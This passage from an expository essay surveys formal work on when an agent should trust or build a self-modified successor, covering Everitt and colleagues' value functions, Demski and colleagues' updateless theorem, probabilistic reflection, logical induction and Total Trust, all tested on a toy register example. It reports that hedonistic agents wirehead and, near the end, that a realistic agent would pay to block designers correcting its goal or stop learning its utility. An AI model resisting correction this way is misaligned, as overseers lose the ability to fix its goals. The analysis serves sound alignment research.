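| Value function | Keep | Replace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Replace |
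| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | Keep |

Working every day is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 every day after the replacement, which adds up to 10. The ignorant agent expects to go on working, so it sees no difference. The realistic agent counts 0.8 for today and nothing afterwards.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each case. For a hedonistic agent, always installing the constant utility function 1 is optimal after every history. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in one self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs also chooses actions that are optimal by the original utility function.

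The proof for the realistic agent goes step by step. Suppose its present policy chooses optimally but installs a policy that would act badly after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, installing that policy would lower its expected utility. Keeping the original policy would have been better, which contradicts the assumption that the choice was optimal.

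The hedonistic function shares the own-belief criterion's flaw, because it judges the successor by the successor's own goal. It is worse in one respect, since the own-belief criterion merely permits a successor with the goal "0 = 0", whereas building one is an optimal choice for a hedonistic predecessor. The theorem still holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its behaviour after the change, so better foresight wouldn't help.

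The realistic agent's safety depends on several assumptions:

- It knows exactly what each modification will do. Everitt and colleagues describe relaxing this as an important next step.
- No modification changes its beliefs, and nobody else modifies it.
- Its utilities and its beliefs about future observations depend on what it does in the world, not on how it modifies itself. This excludes a world that rewards agents for having certain code.
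- Its initial policy maximises the realistic value function, which means that somebody has compared policies over the whole future.

The theorem also covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a later policy may act badly after actions that no version of the agent takes. And the original utility function has to be good. Everitt and colleagues concede that it is nearly tautological to say realistic agents perform well by that function. Their more useful result concerns cases where several policies are equally good. Bill Hibbard had proved that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, while they prove that every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications.

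### Trusting one's own later decisions

An agent that compares policies over its whole future has to work out everything its successor will do, which violates the Vingean principle. Demski and colleagues avoid this by studying an agent that makes one decision at a time. It follows *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, so it chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything.

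Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10. After tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Once the agent has seen heads, it can only lose by paying. Before the toss, however, being disposed to pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so an updateless agent pays. Formally, when it observes o it takes the action a with the highest

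Eₚ[u | I take a on observing o],

where u is its utility function and p is its *prior*, the probabilities it had before any observations.

Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, tells it each time which request this is, and erases its memory of its choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability 0.8, whatever it does now, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2, so it presses red. But if it could press green and also rewire its other self to press green, it would get $10, so it would prefer to modify itself.

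Demski and colleagues' Theorem 3 assumes that such problems don't arise. It states that the agent then never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Let m be an action, available on observing o, that forces the agent to take action b on some other observation o′. Let n be an action that looks the same from outside but changes nothing in the agent. The proof compares these expected utilities:

1. m is worth exactly as much as n, given that the agent takes b on o′ anyway.
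2. This is at most the value of the best pair of actions, one for each observation, in which the action on o modifies nothing.
3. That is at most the value of the best action on o, given that on o′ the agent takes whichever action belongs to the best pair.
4. That equals the value of the best action on o, given that on o′ the agent takes whichever action its own rule picks.
5. That equals the value of the best action on o, with no further condition.

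So some action without self-modification is at least as good as m. The first line is a fairness assumption, meaning that the agent is neither rewarded nor punished for the modification itself. The fourth line rules out the problem with the buttons. The last line uses *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*, the assumption that the agent is certain it will follow its rule on o′. The agent needn't know which action the rule will pick, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle.

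The third line uses *Faith in Joint Argmax*, which is harder to accept. It requires the agent to expect at least as much from "whichever action turns out best" as from the action it now rates highest. Suppose a predecessor sees that writing 2 and 6 is worth $20, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it will pick a wrong pair when it compares them later. A wrong pair costs $1000, so it expects only $9.80 from choosing later and would rather fix the pair now. Demski and colleagues admit that their assumption is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

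They also admit that each modification can change only one decision and can't force further modifications. They expect agents that learn to still face some such limit, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time. Another weakness they admit is that the proof has the agent calculate expectations about its own expectations, which requires a theory of probabilities that refer to themselves. A variant in their appendix uses a simpler form of faith, but requires assuming that learning one of the agent's actions would never change which action is best elsewhere.

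The theorem's main limitation with respect to drift is that the same p and u appear in every line. A successor that works modulo 16 has a different utility function, one with a new world model has different probabilities, and one that tests only the sum follows a different rule. Knowledge of Decision Procedure assigns all of these probability zero, so the theorem excludes most of the drift in question by assumption. It shows that an agent that hasn't drifted has no motive to override its own later decisions, but it doesn't rule out changes the agent is indifferent to.

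Later work has tried to weaken the assumptions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a reply on a personal website, lets the agent's later choices fall short of the best, provided the average shortfall goes to zero as the agent learns. This still allows an agent to lose $1000 on its 10th, 100th and 1000th decisions, and so on, because its average loss goes to zero even though its total loss has no limit. Abram Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) describes an attempt to improve the theorems using Scott Garrabrant's idea of letting an agent's separate decisions communicate, but the first proof sketch was wrong. In *Coherent Care*, Demski reports having many ideas for the next theorem but difficulty narrowing them down to an achievable step.

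### Deferring to a successor's estimates

A predecessor with one fixed prior gets no benefit from a successor that knows better. To benefit, it needs a reason to adopt estimates it couldn't have made itself. Three lines of work give conditions for adopting such estimates.

*Probabilistic reflection* concerns a reasoner's beliefs about its own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the idea. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had developed it as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. Under the new principle, if the reasoner's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, the reasoner is certain that it does. So the reasoner knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly.

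This small gap avoids a contradiction. Let G be the sentence "the reasoner gives G a probability below 0.5".

1. If the reasoner gave G more than 0.5, it would be certain of doing so. It would then be certain that G is false, and would give it 0.
2. If it gave G less than 0.5, it would be certain of that too. It would then be certain that G is true, and would give it 1.
3. So it gives G exactly 0.5. It is certain that the figure lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but not whether it is slightly below 0.5, so it can remain undecided about G.

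*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's account of the result, explains that the proof shows such probabilities exist but not how to compute them. The principle also has a limit that resembles the Löbian obstacle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* shows that a reasoner can satisfy the principle but must assign probability zero to the claim that its probabilities both satisfy it and obey the laws of probability. A predecessor might therefore have this property and be unable to believe that an exact copy has it. The principle also requires no particular belief about the outside world. A reasoner that assigns a probability of 0.99 to a false statement satisfies the principle by knowing that it assigns that probability.

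*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and four colleagues, deals with a reasoner's future beliefs. A *logical inductor* is an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them daily as it thinks longer and receives theorems from a deductive process. Its probabilities today match the ones it expects to have later. If it thought its probability for a statement was equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5 tomorrow, it would assign about 0.7 today.

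Logical inductors also have a property called *self-trust*. Roughly, an inductor's current probability for a statement, given that its later probability will be above some number q, is at least q. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that an exact version of this rule would be undesirable, so the inductor gets only limited-precision access to its later beliefs. Suppose G is now the statement that the inductor's probability for G on day 1000 will be below 0.5. Learning that this probability will be 0.5 or more would prove G false, so the inductor should then give G a probability of 0, but the exact rule would require at least 0.5. With slightly imprecise information, the inductor can't tell which side of 0.5 its later probability will be on.

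Self-trust requires the successor to be the same inductor at a later date, learning from the same deductive process. If that process starts from a false axiom, the inductor will come to believe the axiom and expect to keep believing it. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues point out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Thinking longer may not help with every question. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study estimates based on arguments that fall short of proof, and they expect that valid arguments will sometimes make even a good method's estimates worse.

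Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, consider deference to another reasoner, which they call an expert. They propose that you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather let the expert's probabilities decide than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called *Total Trust*. Let X be any quantity, such as the payoff of an action. For every number t, you must satisfy

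E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t.

Suppose a predecessor thinks it equally likely that the registers store the numbers it writes or store one more than each. Writing 2 and 6 would lose it $490 on average, so it leaves the registers alone. But it believes its successor will assign probability 0.99 to whichever hypothesis is true. The successor will then write 2 and 6 if the registers store the numbers as written, and 1 and 5 if they add one, so the predecessor expects to gain $20 by delegating.

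Older principles of deference do not work well for this successor. One of them, *Reflection*, requires the predecessor to adopt the successor's probabilities once it learns what they are. But if the predecessor learned that the successor gave 0.99 to "no offset", it would be certain that there was no offset and give that hypothesis probability 1. A popular repair, *New Reflection*, has the predecessor adopt the probabilities that the successor would have if the successor also learned what its own probabilities were. This is too weak, because it also permits deference to a successor that always gives 0.99 to the false hypothesis. Delegating to that successor would lose $1000 for certain. Total Trust rules it out, because whenever that successor estimates that writing 2 and 6 is worth $9.80, the predecessor expects writing them to lose $1000.

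Total Trust has to cover every quantity, not only the probabilities of statements, because the value of a bet also depends on the sizes of its gains and losses. In one of Dorst and colleagues' examples, you trust the expert's probability for every statement, even given other statements. But the expert would always take one particular bet on which you expect to lose 0.26.

An expert can deserve this kind of trust without being perfectly calibrated. In an example from *Local Trust*, you would do better to delegate a choice to an adviser, Alice, even though she is overconfident. But Total Trust is a condition on the predecessor's beliefs, so a predecessor that wrongly thinks its successor is well informed can satisfy it. The predecessor must already have an opinion about how the successor's estimates relate to the truth, and both must use the same set of possibilities to describe the world.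 The successor must also apply its probabilities to the predecessor's utilities, because trusting its estimates is no reason to let it act on a goal of its own.

### The three failing successors

The table applies these conditions to the successor that calculates modulo 16, the one that doesn't know about the offset, and the one that tests only the sum. It assumes that the predecessor doesn't know about the offset either.

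| Condition | Works modulo 16 | Doesn't know about the offset | Tests only the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic value function | Rejects it, if the predecessor foresees 10 and 14 | Accepts it | Rejects it, if the predecessor foresees 3 and 5 |
| Demski and colleagues' theorem | Doesn't apply, as there is only one utility function | Gives no reason to change it | Doesn't apply, as there is only one decision rule |
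| Probabilistic reflection, logical induction | Don't apply to goals | Raise no objection | Don't apply to rules for acting |
| Total Trust | Assumes the predecessor's utilities | Accepts it | Rejects it, if the checker supplies the estimates |

The realistic value function handles the changed goal and the faulty checker best, because the predecessor scores what it expects the successor to write. If the successor picks at random between the pairs it accepts, the predecessor expects a loss from either fault and refuses to build the successor. But if the successor always finds 2 and 6 first, the predecessor expects $20 and accepts the successor despite the fault. Accepting it is reasonable as long as the prediction also covers any later change to the search.

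None of the conditions detects the missing offset. The predecessor predicts the result using the same false statement that the successor uses to choose the numbers, so it expects $20 and loses $1000.

### What the predecessor's standards cost

Suppose the predecessor is sure that there is no offset, but the successor has run tests and found one. The successor will write 1 and 5, which will store 2 and 6 and earn $20. The predecessor predicts that the registers will hold 1 and 5 and expects to lose $1000. It therefore refuses to build the successor, which the own-belief criterion would have accepted.

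A predecessor that allows for its own mistakes can avoid this. As with the write instruction, delegating is worthwhile if the predecessor thinks the successor has a probability above about 0.9804 of being right about the offset. A predecessor that judges by its own beliefs can therefore accept a successor that disagrees with it, but the successor's better evidence counts only as much as the predecessor already expects it to.

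Mistakes in the goal are harder to correct. Suppose the designers meant the product to be 12 but typed 15, so that the predecessor aims for 3 and 5. They notice the error and offer to install a successor with the right goal. The predecessor uses its own utility function to judge that this successor will lose $1000 by writing 2 and 6, while an unchanged one will earn $20. It would therefore give up as much as $1020 to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues recognise that realistic agents resist such changes. They add that an agent meant to learn its utility function gradually may modify itself to stop learning, and that an agent may remove its own tendency to explore if exploring lowers its expected utility.

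An updateless agent can also be stuck with its prior. In a variant of the coin problem by Demski and colleagues, the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some demonstration tosses. The predictor bases the reward on how likely the agent is to pay, averaged over all the demonstrations the agent might have seen. The agent then ignores the demonstration and always pays, because the average coin in its prior is fair. If this coin lands heads 99% of the time, the agent loses $8.90 per toss on average. Its choice is correct by its prior, but if the prior is wrong about which coins are common, no number of tosses will make the agent stop. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes an attempt to let some probabilities change without the agent updating on all its evidence.

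The predecessor may also fail to recognize a good successor because it lacks the necessary concepts. Suppose it knows its successor will pick two numbers that add to 8, but doesn't understand the quadratic equation the successor uses to find them. If it treats the choice as a random guess among the nine possible pairs, it expects to lose about $773, so it turns down a successor that would never make a mistake. To accept this successor, the predecessor needs another reason to trust the method, such as a record of correct answers or a proof that covers every pair the method can produce.

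A good record may not be enough if the successor has a new ontology. Total Trust assumes that both agents describe the world with the same set of possibilities. If the successor distinguishes states that the predecessor can't describe, the predecessor can't work out what it would expect given the successor's estimate. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over the agent's actions and observations, but a founder that wants a road cares about the ground between the village and the city rather than its own actions and observations.
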